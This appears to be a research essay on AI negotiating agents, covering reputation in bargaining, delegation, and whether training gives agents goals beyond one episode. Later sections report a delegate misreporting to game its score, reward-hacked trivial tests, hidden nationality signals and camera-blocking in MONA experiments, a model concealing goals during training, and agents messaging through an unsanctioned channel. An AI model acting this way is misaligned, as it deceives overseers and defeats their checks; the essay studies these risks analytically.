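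Suppose the supplier and the buyer each demand 6 of the 10. Whichever gives in gets 4, so holding out is worth an extra 2 if the other side gives in first. If each day's delay reduces a deal's value by 1%, a side that could settle for 4 loses 0.04 by waiting another day. Waiting is worthwhile only if the other side has at least a 2% chance (0.04/2) of giving in that day. Each day without a concession raises the probability that the other side really is obstinate.

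As the chance of a truly obstinate type approaches zero, the delay disappears. *Bargaining and Reputation* finds that, in this limit, the more patient side gets the larger share if each side could be any of a rich set of types.

In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested the model in the laboratory by introducing obstinate types, and found that the human participants imitated them. All of the gain from this imitation comes from the current deal. A supplier with γ = 0 would still feign obstinacy against a single buyer if it expected the buyer to give in, but it would never refuse a final offer of 2 to impress later buyers. Stubborn bargaining is therefore evidence of a cross-episode goal only if the negotiator keeps it up when it can no longer improve the current deal.

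### The value of an established name on eBay

The theory predicts when a record can raise payoff, but not how much real records are worth. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, measured this in a randomised field experiment. An established dealer with a high reputation sold batches of vintage postcards in matched pairs, one under his usual identity and the other under a new one. Buyers were willing to pay more under the established identity, by 8.1% of the selling price.

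The same person ran every account, so the dealer's skill and his interest in future sales were the same under every name. The experiment therefore separates the value of the record from the qualities of the negotiator.

The premium is large compared with the cost of a single concession. If a seller has a γ of 0.9 from one sale to the next, a lasting premium of 8.1% is worth 8.1 × 0.9/0.1, or about 73% of the price of one sale. But a record like this dealer's takes many sales to build. The experiment shows that having the record was valuable, but it doesn't measure what the record cost him, so we can't tell whether building it was profitable.

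A second part of the experiment compared new sellers with and without negative feedback. In the 2003 working-paper version, where the main premium was 7.6%, Resnick and colleagues report that one or two negative ratings had no effect on a new seller's prices, even though these sellers had few positive ones. In the supplier example, by contrast, accepting a single offer of 2 permanently ruins the record. If real counterparts overlook minor lapses, a negotiator has less to lose from one and so less reason to sacrifice anything to avoid it.

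These were auctions, so the seller didn't haggle. The seller's reputation was also for honest dealing rather than toughness. Buyers pay more to a seller they trust because they run less risk of a bad purchase, and this benefits both sides. A reputation for toughness changes how the two sides divide the gains without increasing them, and it can reduce them.

### A reputation for toughness

In *Tough guys finish last*, Tinsley, O'Connor and Sullivan (2002) paired relative novices with relative experts to negotiate by email. They told a randomly chosen half of the novices that their counterpart was an expert in *distributive* negotiation, which means claiming as much as possible of a fixed amount. Experts given this reputation for toughness got worse results than the other experts. Because the reputation was assigned at random, the difference came from what the novices believed rather than from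 how tough the experts really were.

*Origins of Reputation*, a later study of negotiators, cites the same research for the opposite case. People trust a negotiator with a positive reputation more, talk more openly about their interests and priorities, and use fewer defensive tactics. A novice who expects a tough counterpart has reason to do the reverse. If the parts buyer was known for driving hard bargains with its suppliers, a supplier might hide that it cares most about its production schedule. The buyer would then find it harder to offer slower delivery in exchange for a lower price, and both sides could end up worse off.

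This can't happen in the monthly supplier example, because the two sides always have exactly 10 to divide and the buyer knows that 6 will be enough. A general warning that someone is tough doesn't tell a counterpart which offer will succeed, and in negotiations over several issues the amount to divide depends on what the two sides tell each other. Toughness is therefore more likely to raise payoff in repeated haggling over a single price than in complex contracts. However, Tinsley and colleagues gave the experts a label for one negotiation, and a negotiator who had earned such a reputation over years might also have learned to manage its effects.

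*Origins of Reputation* also tests whether negotiators' conduct strongly affects their reputations if they are prominent but has little or no effect if few people notice them. To the extent that this is true, an obscure negotiator that sacrifices payoff for the sake of its reputation gains little or nothing in return.

### AI agents with records

AI buyers and sellers may not respond to a record of past conduct as the theory assumes. In *CoopEval* (2026), language-model agents played social dilemmas, games in which each player does better by acting selfishly but all do better if they all cooperate. Agents cooperated significantly less when they were given information about their co-players' past conduct than when they played the same co-players repeatedly. Adding higher-order information about a co-player's past made the results slightly worse.

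The agents also cooperated less with players that had cooperated in the previous round than with players that had no history. If buyers behaved this way, a supplier would lose by building a good record. Reputation worked better when further rounds were less likely, although a shorter expected future should give agents less reason to protect one. In the reputation games, 58% of the agents' explanations for their decisions mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions.

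*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) also found weak enforcement in a simulated market, where language models acted as experts and consumers over 16 rounds, with and without reputation. The experts could sell consumers too much treatment or too little, or overcharge them. Repeated dealings did little to restrain dishonest experts, because the consumers did not punish them. Among experts told to care about everyone's total income, reputation reduced undertreatment and overcharging but increased overtreatment. The study varied whose income the experts cared about, but not whether they cared about later rounds.

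Other experiments give agents a track record and a reason to protect it. The merchants in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) are language models told to maximise long-run sales. Each sees its star rating every round but has to discover for itself that false claims lower it. These merchants revise product listings, though, and don't bargain. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), agents form opinions of one another through direct encounters and gossip, and use them to choose partners. This paper studies cooperation rather than how agents divide a bargaining surplus.

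*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* is the experiment closest to the supplier example. Five parties negotiate a series of projects, and each deal needs the support of four. One party secretly wants the talks to fail. The others carry trust scores, but not transcripts, from one project to the next. They identified the saboteur within a few games, but their results did not improve significantly unless their instructions explained how to use the scores. With that guidance, the rate of agreement rose by up to 23 percentage points.

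This gain comes from information carried over between negotiations. The same parties meet every time and keep their scores private, so nobody builds a public record that a new counterpart could read. The agreement rate is also a poor measure of payoff. In the version without trust scores, GPT-5.4-Mini with reasoning off reached agreement in 99.5% of games, but 67.8% of those agreements gave at least one party less than its minimum.

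None of these experiments varies both how well a negotiator adapts and whether it has a cross-episode goal, and apparently no published experiment does. A direct test could use the monthly supplier with a wider range of offers and several rounds of haggling. A weak and a strong model would each play the supplier, instructed to maximise either the present month's payoff or the whole year's. Each would face a new buyer every month, and the buyers would see its record in half of the runs. If a cross-episode goal helps only through reputation, the year-long instruction should raise payoff only when buyers can see the record. Comparing the two models under the one-month instruction would measure the gain from better bargaining without such a goal.

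## Must the negotiator itself hold those interests?

The year-long instruction in such a test would give the AI its own interest in later months. A firm could instead hold that interest itself and tell the AI only how much a bad ending to this month's talks would cost. The AI would then aim for the best score in that month alone, yet reject the same low offers as a negotiator that cared about the whole year.

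### Charging for a spoiled record

This is possible because of the *principle of optimality*, which the mathematician Richard Bellman made the basis of dynamic programming, a method for solving problems that involve a series of decisions. Someone facing such a series doesn't have to plan all of it at once. It's enough to know the value of each situation that the present decision could lead to, assuming good decisions from then on. A negotiator should therefore choose the move that maximises the expected value of

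*u*₀ + γ*V*(*s*),

where *u*₀ is the payoff of this episode, *s* is the situation at its end, and *V*(*s*) is what all later episodes are worth at the start of the next one. The second term is the continuation value.

The monthly supplier can be in only two situations, because its record either is clean or shows that it once accepted 2. At γ = 0.9, a clean record brings in 6 a month, for a total value of 60, and a record that shows the 2 brings in 2 a month, for a total of 20. Accepting 2 this month therefore costs the supplier 0.9 × (60 − 20) = 36 in later months.

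Suppose the supplier uses an AI as its *delegate*, meaning a person or program that negotiates for a principal. The AI's score each month is that month's payoff, minus 36 if it accepts an offer of 2. Accepting scores 2 − 36 = −34 and refusing scores 0, so the AI refuses. It needs no memory of earlier months, and the supplier could use a different AI each month.

The right charge depends on the firm's patience, γ. At γ = 0.5 the charge is 4, and the AI still refuses. At γ = 1/3 it is 2 and the AI is indifferent, which is the same threshold as for a supplier that bargains for itself. At γ = 0.2 it is 1, and the AI accepts.

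An instruction to accept nothing below 6 has the same effect in an ordinary month. But suppose a buyer offers 40 for twenty months' worth of goods at once, or 2 per month's worth. An AI with the charge would accept, since 40 − 36 = 4 is better than nothing, but an AI with the fixed minimum would refuse, and the firm would miss out on a gain of 4.

Nobody could tell the AI with the charge from one that wants the most money over the whole year just by looking at its refusals. The firm could find out which one it has by setting the charge to zero while buyers continued to check the record. The first AI would then accept 2, and the second would still refuse.

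A charge can also work when the firm can't observe what its delegate does. *The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (Cabral, 2005) describes a firm whose buyers can't tell whether it made a product carefully until they use it. Careless products always break, careful ones occasionally do, and buyers pay nothing for a while after a breakdown. Suppose a working product is worth 1 to buyers, care costs 0.3 per sale, careful products break 10% of the time, and buyers pay nothing for one period. With a discount factor of 0.9, Cabral's equations imply that each breakdown costs the firm about 0.50 in later sales.

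If the product breaks, the firm can charge this 0.50 to a manager who cares only about the present sale. Carelessness then costs the manager 0.50, while care costs 0.3 plus a one-in-ten chance of the 0.50 charge, or 0.35 on average. The manager therefore takes care, even though the firm sees only whether the product broke.

### Firms that outlast their managers

Firms often outlast the people who make their decisions. *Corporate culture and economic theory* (Kreps, 1990) offers an explanation of how a firm can still keep a good reputation. *A Retrospective* (Itoh, 2016) explains that the firm in this theory is an intangible name, and the reputation belongs to the name rather than to any individual. A series of short-lived employers make decisions under that name, and each needs a stake in keeping its reputation good.

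That stake can come from selling the name. The notes *Kreps (1990)* (2016) give a numerical version in which a seller buys a name at price *p*, trades under it for one period and then sells it. Honouring a buyer's trust earns 1 and abusing it earns 2, but an abused name becomes worthless. A seller that honours trust gets *p* back and gains 1 overall, while one that abuses it gains 2 − *p*. Honouring trust is therefore better when *p* is more than 1, even for a seller with no interest in what happens after it leaves.

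The resale price has the same effect as the charge of 36, except that it comes from the next owner rather than a principal's estimate. A seller that kept the name forever would need a discount factor of at least 1/2 to honour trust. At exactly 1/2, being trusted in all later periods is worth 1, which is also the price a short-lived seller has to exceed. However, according to the notes, nothing in the model determines the price. The model also has an equilibrium in which buyers never trust anyone and a name is worth nothing.

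Itoh cites a 1999 paper by Steven Tadelis for a formal analysis of reputation as something firms can trade. *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names* (Deb, 2012) shows that, in equilibrium, consumers can continue to trust a reputable name even after they see its owner sell it. Replacing a firm's AI negotiator is a smaller change, since the owner stays the same, but counterparts may still wonder whether the new AI has different instructions.

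It may even help to have one person hold the long-term interest and another make the decisions. According to Business Record's *University Research*, Thomas Rietz of the University of Iowa and his colleagues found, both in theory and in an experiment, that firms with separate owners and managers could focus more on their long-run reputations and avoid short-term temptations. The chance to repair a damaged reputation made cheating more likely, especially in firms whose owners also managed them. These findings concern honest dealing, so they may not carry over to haggling.

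### Instructions that make a refusal believable

The supplier can keep its AI's instructions secret, because buyers respond to the record of refusals. If it can prove to buyers what the instructions are, it may not need a record. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, considers a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The seller knows this and won't believe the buyer's claim that it will pay no more than $16,000. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party under which it forfeits $5,000 if it pays more. Paying $17,000 would then leave the buyer $2,000 worse off than walking away. If the seller can see that the bet is binding, its best choice is to take the $16,000.

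The bet penalises conceding, and instructions to a delegate can serve the same purpose. In another of Schelling's examples, a board of directors authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000 and can't meet again for several months. A seller who knows this has nothing to gain by arguing with the agent.

But these commitments are open to doubt, because the buyer would rather pay $17,000 than lose the house. Schelling notes that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. The seller could also appeal to the board if it were within reach. The supplier's position is stronger. If a buyer bypassed the AI and offered the firm's owner 2, the owner would also refuse, to protect the record. The instruction is believable because the owner doesn't want to change it, though that would no longer be true in a final month.

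Buyers who doubt the owner's patience may still test the AI with low offers. A negotiator with its own long-term goal would face the same doubts, since buyers can't see its goals either. It may be easier for a firm to show buyers a written limit than for a negotiator to prove its motives.

Commitments can also prevent a deal. A buyer committed to paying no more than $16,000 and a seller committed to accepting no less than $19,000 won't trade, even though both would gain from a price in between. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models two sides that each commit by attaching a penalty to their own concessions. Bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately, but the model also has equilibria with delay.

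Schelling describes another kind of delegate, one with interests of its own. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private driver, because backing down would hurt its reputation in later accident cases. The company is a negotiator with a cross-episode goal that benefits the driver. But the employee who settles the claim doesn't need to share that goal, because the company can tell them what to refuse, as the supplier does with its AI.

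A principal also has to give its delegate a reason to bargain well. For example, an AI that only has to get 6 has no reason to try for 7, so the firm should also score it on how much it gets above the minimum. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* examines how a seller can design one contract that both motivates an intermediary and gives the seller an advantage over the buyer.

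### Learning from other negotiations

A firm can also keep its experience outside the negotiator. Drexler argues in section 16 of *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that centralised learning will probably dominate the development of advanced AI agents. Many copies of an agent work separately and send records of their work to a central developer. The developer trains an improved version on all the records, tests it, and distributes it to every copy.

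When *N* agents pool their experience, they gather a given amount in 1/*N* of the time, and each agent's share of the training cost is also 1/*N*. A firm with 100 parts buyers, each handling one negotiation a month, would collect as many records in a month as a single buyer would in more than eight years. Drexler gives the example of self-driving cars, which improve through the pooled experience of a fleet. He argues that cars that learned only from their own driving couldn't compete on performance or safety.

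An individual agent in this arrangement doesn't learn from "its own" experience. Drexler adds that the pooled data may include actions that improve learning but lower the reward of the agent that takes them. For example, the firm might have one parts buyer in twenty open at $5.50 to find out how suppliers react. That buyer would probably lose some deals, and all the others would later benefit. Only the firm would have an interest in those later negotiations, though an observer might think the buyer was sacrificing payoff for their sake. Drexler treats collecting data across tasks as a bounded task too.

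The comparison with cars has limits. The advantage of pooling depends on the agents having similar tasks, and suppliers can adapt to what the buyers learn. If all 100 buyers run on the same software, a weakness that a supplier finds in one exists in all of them.

Kraus describes KBAGENT, a small working example that predates large language models. It extends QOAgent, the program that sorts its counterparts into types. KBAGENT negotiates with each person only once, but it has a small database of other people's past negotiations. It uses the database to estimate how likely a person is to accept each proposal and which proposals that person might make.

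Kraus and her colleagues tested KBAGENT in negotiations over a tobacco treaty and a job offer. It achieved higher payoffs than QOAgent. It also reached significantly better agreements than people did in both roles of each scenario, while QOAgent had done significantly better than people in only one. These results show that a negotiator can benefit from past negotiations without having taken part in them.

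The records were less useful when the form of the talks changed. Kraus and her colleagues later let people type freely, and added a module to translate their messages for KBAGENT. Its payoffs were relatively low, because people in these chats tended to settle one issue at a time, while KBAGENT proposed complete agreements. So the researchers developed a new agent, NegoChat, that could handle partial agreements.

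### When the firm gets the figure wrong

The charge of 36 is based on every buyer seeing the supplier's record. If only one buyer in five sees it, a supplier that always refuses 2 averages 1.2 a month, and one that always accepts it earns 2. A firm that kept the charge at 36 would therefore lose 40% of its income.

Not every error is this costly. When the only offers are 2 and 6, any charge above 2 makes the AI refuse the low offer, so a firm that estimated its loss at 10 instead of 36 would still get the right decision. The same error would matter if a buyer offered 20 for ten months' worth of goods. With a charge of 10, the AI would accept, leaving the firm 16 worse off than if it had refused.

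A negotiator with its own interest in later months would have to make the same estimate and could make the same mistakes. It would have an advantage only if it learned something the firm didn't know. Suppose a buyer reveals during the talks that buyers will stop sharing records next month, so accepting 2 would do no harm later. A negotiator with a year-long goal could then accept, while an AI with a fixed charge would still refuse.

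The firm could avoid this by giving its AI a rule instead of a fixed figure, such as a charge of 36 if later buyers will be able to see the deal and nothing if they won't. The AI would then have to predict whether later buyers will be able to see the deal, but only to work out its score for the present month.

Other consequences are hard to put a number on. A deal might save $5,000 but reveal the firm's production plans to a supplier that also sells to its competitors, and the firm's managers may disagree about how much that matters. They can still forbid the AI to reveal the plans. Schelling similarly thinks that commitments usually have to rest on a principle. In a wage negotiation, it's hard to hold firm at a figure like $2.07½ unless a principle, such as cost-of-living increases, justifies it. An AI can follow a principle without caring about the later benefits that led the firm to choose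 it.

Unforeseen events are harder to handle, and Kreps thought that economists lacked a framework for them. When its instructions don't settle a question, the AI can stop and ask a person. Drexler accepts that this might be an intolerable burden if a single agent needed advice on every common situation it met, but argues that the burden becomes acceptably small when many agents share the answers. If the talks move too fast for the AI to ask, a negotiator that understood and shared the firm's long-term aims could do better than one with only a list of instructions.

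### Could the negotiator distort the figure?

A delegate whose score depends on an estimate of the future has a reason to influence that estimate. Suppose the supplier's AI reports whether other buyers will hear about a deal, and the firm uses the report to set the charge. A buyer offers 2. If the AI truthfully reports that others will hear, accepting would score −34, so it refuses and scores 0. If it falsely reports that the buyer has promised to keep quiet, there is no charge, and it scores 2 by accepting. The firm then gains 2 now and loses 36 later. Because the AI benefits immediately, it could have an incentive to misreport without any cross-episode goal.

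A fixed charge for accepting a price below 6 gives the AI less opportunity to do this, but it could still disguise a concession. It might avoid the charge by agreeing to a price of 6 and including free delivery that costs the firm 4, so the firm would earn only 2. Other buyers who found out about the delivery would start asking for the same. Schelling describes something similar in wage talks, where a side can back down from a commitment to a wage figure by switching to fringe benefits that nobody can convert into wages.

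Drexler gives a more extreme example of a system that raises its measured results by harmful means. Its objective is to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts, and it can read from and write to the internet. Such a system could bet that prices will fall, then profit by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

Drexler also argues that optimising an AI adviser for results encourages it to manipulate its clients' decisions, but that optimising it for results given each possible action need not. The firm could apply this by having a separate system forecast what a spoiled record would cost, and scoring that system only on accuracy. Its score would then not rise when the negotiator accepted 2.

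Another safeguard is to reset the charge before each negotiation, using evidence the delegate doesn't control. This could include what buyers have recently offered to suppliers with clean and spoiled records. A delegate that cares only about this month has no reason to mislead the firm about next month's charge, but a negotiator with a cross-episode goal might have one, and could spend months building a false picture of what its reputation is worth.

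However, resetting the charge doesn't deter a false report about the present deal. The correction would come only next month, when it no longer matters to this month's delegate and the supplier's record has already been spoiled. To prevent this, the firm has to fix the charge, or the evidence it will rely on, before an offer arrives and keep it unchanged until the talks end. A buyer who knew the charge was fixed would also find the AI's refusals more credible.

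The firm could instead hold back part of the AI's score until it sees what later buyers offer. The AI would then gain less from a false report, because later offers could reveal that the report was false. But its score would depend on later negotiations. If the firm also trained the AI on these scores, it would reward the AI for affecting those negotiations, and might give it the interest that the charge was meant to replace.

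## Does training a negotiator to adapt give it goals that outlast the negotiation?

Training can give a negotiator an interest in later months if its score depends on them. If the score covers only the present month, training doesn't directly reward the negotiator for giving something up now to benefit a later month. The negotiator could still do so if it learns a goal with no time limit, if the training method links one month to the next, or if the firm later gives it a memory.

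### What a one-month score rewards

Suppose every supplier makes the parts buyer the offer described earlier, an introduction that costs $500 this month and saves $800 next month. The buyer's payoff then depends on what it did last month as well as what it does now:

| | Refuses to pay | Pays for an introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Started the month without an introduction | $2,500 | $2,000 |
| Started the month with one | $3,300 | $2,800 |

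Paying lowers the month's payoff by $500 in both rows. *Policy-gradient* methods, a standard kind of reinforcement learning, make a move more likely if it earned more than expected and less likely if it earned less. If each month's payoff counts only towards the moves made in that month, the buyer learns to refuse to pay. Always paying would earn the buyer $2,800 a month and never paying would earn $2,500, but the training doesn't compare these two policies.

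Carlsmith discusses a similar case in *Scheming AIs*, where an agent can take a reward of 1 or give the next day's agent a reward of 10. As he understands it, policy-gradient methods teach the agent to take the 1. He is less sure about an agent that can't tell whether the previous day's agent helped it. On days when it had been helped, it would get more reward than it expected, and training might reinforce whatever it did on those days, including helping the next day's agent.

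The agent in Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma is in this position because it observes nothing. When they trained it with a simple policy-gradient method that counted only the present reward, it almost never learned to cooperate with its future self. This result supports Carlsmith's main claim, though it comes from a very small agent.

### Training methods that link episodes

The same agent often learned to cooperate when Krueger and colleagues added a second layer of selection, called *population-based training*. Many learners train in parallel, and at regular intervals the method replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, judged here by their reward in the interval's last step. Consistent cooperators score higher in that step than consistent defectors, so selection can favour cooperation even though each learner's own training pushes it to defect. Cooperation was more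 common with larger populations and more frequent selection.

A firm could create the same pressure by accident. Suppose it runs 100 parts buyers and every six months replaces the 20 that earned least in the latest month with copies of the 20 that earned most. Buyers that always pay for introductions would tend to spread, since they earn $300 more a month than those that never do. Carlsmith thinks this kind of selection may be much weaker than the training within each episode, though this depends on the details.

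Some learners cooperated without any second layer. *Q-learning* keeps a running estimate of each action's value, which in this test was the action's average reward so far. When the agent started with a false memory of a bad result from defecting, it learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Without that false memory, it always learned to defect.

The cooperation came from misassigned credit, not foresight. An agent that usually cooperates has usually cooperated on the previous step too, so it credits cooperating with rewards that the earlier move produced. If the agent switches to defecting, it gains once and then gets −1/2 each time, until cooperating looks just as good again. A firm that judged tactics by their average payoff could make the same mistake, because months in which a buyer pays for an introduction may also tend to be months that began with one.

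Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that the benefit of cooperating goes to another learner. This reduced cooperation nearly to the level seen without population-based training, although it still reached 20% in some runs with ten learners and selection after every step. All the Q-learning agents learned to defect. The firm could similarly rotate its buyers among divisions, so that each introduction benefits a different buyer. But context swapping didn't work in a simulated news service, where each recommender changed its readers' interests and the copies of the environment became less alike.

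### Rewarding several attempts

Developers sometimes link episodes on purpose. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained language-model agents on their total reward over up to three attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt, the agent wrote a reflection on what went wrong and started again from the same position. Rewards from later attempts counted towards earlier moves, with a discount factor of 0.6 per attempt.

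Suppose an agent has up to three attempts at a task and stops once it succeeds. Success earns 1 on the first attempt, and the reward is multiplied by 0.6 for each later attempt. The agent can guess, with a 30% chance of success on every attempt, or spend the first attempt exploring, which gives it a 90% chance on each of the other two. The expected discounted reward is 0.30 + 0.13 + 0.05 = 0.48 for guessing and 0.54 + 0.03 = 0.57 for exploring, so training across all three attempts favours exploring. Training on single attempts would favour guessing, since exploring earns nothing on the first attempt.

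Jiang and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, and gave both kinds of training the same number of attempts. Success rates were 11 percentage points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning in the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 points higher in Minesweeper and 19 points higher in a simulated web shop. They did not measure whether an agent would pass up a likely success in one attempt to do better in the next, so the gains could also come from better use of past failures. None of their four environments involved negotiation.

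The same method would not necessarily teach the parts buyer to pay for introductions. At a discount factor of 0.6, next month's saving of $800 is worth $480 now, which is less than the $500 an introduction costs. An introduction that cost $400 would be worth buying in the first two months but not in the third, because nothing after the third month counts in the training. In Carlsmith's terms, the three months would form a single incentivised episode.

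### Shortening the horizon

Developers can also shorten the span over which training rewards results. *MONA*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, tests a method that trains each step only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval score. The score makes up for the lost foresight by reflecting how useful the step seems likely to be later. This resembles the firm's charge for a spoiled record, with the overseer's estimate in place of the continuation value. The paper includes a proof that if the approval score exactly matches the value of the best possible continuation, the method produces a policy that is optimal over the whole episode.

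In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The overseer checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing the tests also counted towards writing them, and the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. It scored well in training but badly on more thorough, hidden tests. With MONA, it scored lower in training and higher on the hidden tests. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times with each method.

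In another experiment, run five times with each method, a model had to rewrite a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its wording, for example by describing the same finances more negatively. Its decisions didn't depend on nationality when it was trained with MONA.

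In both experiments, the models learned to use an early step to influence a later one only when training rewarded them for the later result. But the two steps belonged to a single episode, and the models gave up little reward in the first step to influence the second. The experiments therefore don't test whether a model would accept a worse deal in one negotiation to gain in another.

A third environment was a small grid where an agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for each move. A camera was supposed to end the episode after the first box. An agent trained with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera and push in a second box, but one trained on single steps didn't.

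The approval score has to come from a forecast rather than observed results. *MONA* reports that when the score was based on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from the rewritten loan applications, the model began signalling nationality again. A firm that set its negotiator's charge from the observed results of each deal would run a similar risk.

The paper's closest test to bargaining is an auction experiment in an appendix. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each had the higher limit in half of them. When the agents learned from one auction at a time, they bid up to their limits. When they learned from the whole series, the researchers expected them to take turns. The agent with the lower limit would drop out and let the other win for as little as a penny, giving up its chance of winning that auction in return for cheaper wins later.

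The agents did try to coordinate. Some told each other their limits, and others signalled them through their opening bids, such as 0.0001 for a high limit and 0.01 for a low one. Their rewards rose when they coordinated, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits. The researchers call the result inconclusive and suspect problems with the training setup, which had several learners and very long episodes. Still, rewarding the agents for the whole series did not produce lasting cooperation.

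### An aim with no time limit

Training on a short horizon removes the reward for long-term plans, but it doesn't fully determine which goals a model learns. Like the gold-coin collector described earlier, a buyer trained on completely separate months could learn a goal of getting good terms that isn't limited to the current month. If the firm later used it in a trade where suppliers offer introductions, it might start paying for them to get better terms in later months.

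Carlsmith's basic case for expecting goals that extend beyond the episode is that goals don't come with time limits by default, and a developer may have to do extra work to add one. A model with five minutes to solve a maths problem may still have the goal of getting it solved after time runs out. A model may also measure time in messages or simulated steps rather than days, so a limit it learned in training may not match the end of a real negotiation.

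The main counterargument is that training penalizes these goals whenever pursuing them lowers reward within the episode. If the maths model spent its five minutes writing an appeal for others to solve the problem, it would score badly. Developers can also look for such goals. The firm could include introductions in the buyer's training and score only the present month, so that paying for an introduction lowers the buyer's score.

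This works best before the model understands that it is in training. A buyer that wants good terms indefinitely, and knows that paying would lead the firm to change that goal, might refuse the introduction in training and pay for it later. Its refusal would look the same as one from a buyer that doesn't care about later months. Carlsmith describes ways this could happen but does not estimate how often a trained negotiator would end up with such a goal.

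A developer can also extend the episode by revising rewards after it ends. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that wants to make sure nobody ever edits its recorded reward, which would give it a reason to seek power indefinitely. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers whether an AI that seeks reward would also respond to rewards computed and assigned long after its episode. The firm that holds back part of its negotiator's score until later offers arrive should therefore decide in advance when the score becomes final.

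*Non-myopia stories*, a collection of arguments about why an AI might come to care about more than its current training episode, treats caring beyond the episode as a sign of a flaw in training. That applies to the parts buyer if the firm scored it on single months, but not to Jiang and colleagues' agents, whose training was meant to make them consider later attempts.

### Memory and shared channels

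A firm can also connect negotiations after training ends, for example by letting the parts buyer leave notes for its later runs. Suppose the buyer writes in March, "Refuse anything above $7 until September, so that suppliers stop asking for more." A buyer that cares only about March loses nothing by writing this. If April's run treats the note as an instruction, it may turn down a profitable deal at $7.50 for the sake of later months.

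This can happen even if neither run has a lasting goal of its own, because the notes carry the plan from one run to the next. The firm can read and delete such a note, which is much easier than finding a goal inside a trained model. A model may also make little use of its notes, as in *E-Commerce Bench*.

A developer that tries to keep runs separate may not succeed, because the separation depends on how the system is deployed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes exchanging messages through an unsanctioned channel.

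### Are current systems bounded in time?

In a 2019 discussion of Drexler's work, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, later the senior author of *MONA*, said that current techniques all produced systems "bounded in the time horizon they are optimizing over". He thought it unclear how those techniques could produce very long-term planning. The one concrete exception he found somewhat plausible was that powerful reinforcement learning in a very complex environment might find an agent that plans far ahead because the environment requires it.

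The doubt about planning has held up less well than the claim about training. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), current agents can complete some tasks that would take people weeks. The agents' own working time may differ, but tasks of this size usually require a plan with many dependent steps. An agent that can plan this way may still have no goals that outlast its task.

Shah's remark still holds in one sense as a claim about training. Training can't directly reward results that come after it ends, and developers choose how much of the training period each reward covers. Jiang and colleagues extended that span from one attempt to three and could have extended it further.

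But a system trained on rewards over a limited period may still have goals that extend beyond it. Shah's remark confuses the limit on rewards with a limit on goals if "optimizing over" refers to the system's own goals. A buyer trained on single months may have learned the goal of getting good terms indefinitely, and METR's task lengths can't show whether it has. Offering the buyer a worse deal now in exchange for a later gain could show this, provided it has no reason to think that its answer will affect its training.

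## Does the comprehensive-services case against agents confuse the two?

Drexler argues that competition gives people little reason to build a system with open-ended goals. Firms compete partly by bargaining, so his argument would have a serious gap if good bargaining required such goals. But his argument is about what people have reason to build, and training may give a negotiator goals that outlast its negotiations whether or not anyone wants that.

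### Drexler's argument

Drexler considers two reasons for thinking AGI agents are almost unavoidable. One is that AI capable of improving itself would naturally become such an agent. He replies that AI research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as designing chips and developing training algorithms, and that none requires universal competence. AI systems can take over these tasks one at a time without any system rewriting itself.

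Drexler disputes the other reason, that AGI agents would be too valuable to resist. He argues that people value AI for what it does for them, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or disarming an opponent. He expects scientific curiosity and long-standing ambitions to encourage work on AGI agents anyway, but writes that the more powerful pressures of military and economic competition "do not in themselves call for such agents".

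Drexler defines a *service* as a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. He thinks practically all useful tasks are naturally limited in scope and duration. A translation system may need to know a great deal about history and chemistry, but it has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that a wide range of goals would lead an AI to protect itself and acquire resources. Drexler answers that these subgoals help only with goals of indefinite scope and duration, so a system translating a sentence would waste effort by pursuing them.

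Drexler also separates human-like skills from human-like goals. He argues that people's life goals don't arise from learning to do bounded tasks, however many they learn. This is a reason to doubt that agents will develop lives of their own when trained in open-ended environments and rewarded for curiosity, as some researchers do. On his view, the parts buyer could learn patience and bluffing from thousands of human negotiators without acquiring their career ambitions.

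Drexler then divides decisions between AI and people. In markets and on battlefields, faster reactions and better decisions can justify giving AI control over tactics, despite the risks. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and depend less on speed, and people can evaluate the advice they receive. A system that could make excellent strategic decisions could suggest excellent options instead, and senior decision-makers will probably want to keep their authority. In the parts-buyer example, the AI would choose each offer, and the firm's managers would decide how much a good record with suppliers is worth.

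Drexler's 2019 report mentions negotiating in passing, while arguing that AI systems need not collude. He writes that fixed functions cannot negotiate or adapt their behaviour to another agent's purpose. This is true of a program that answers one problem and never sees the reply. But a language model also stays fixed once its training ends, and it can still negotiate because it produces each message from the transcript so far. This is how the models in the car purchases and supply contracts changed their offers in response to the other side.

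Drexler's remark about fixed functions therefore confuses software that doesn't change with behaviour that doesn't adapt. Elsewhere he avoids this mistake by distinguishing learning from competence, and points out that a released system can perform its task skilfully without changing. That distinction supports his wider argument, because it means a stable service can haggle.

### What language models changed

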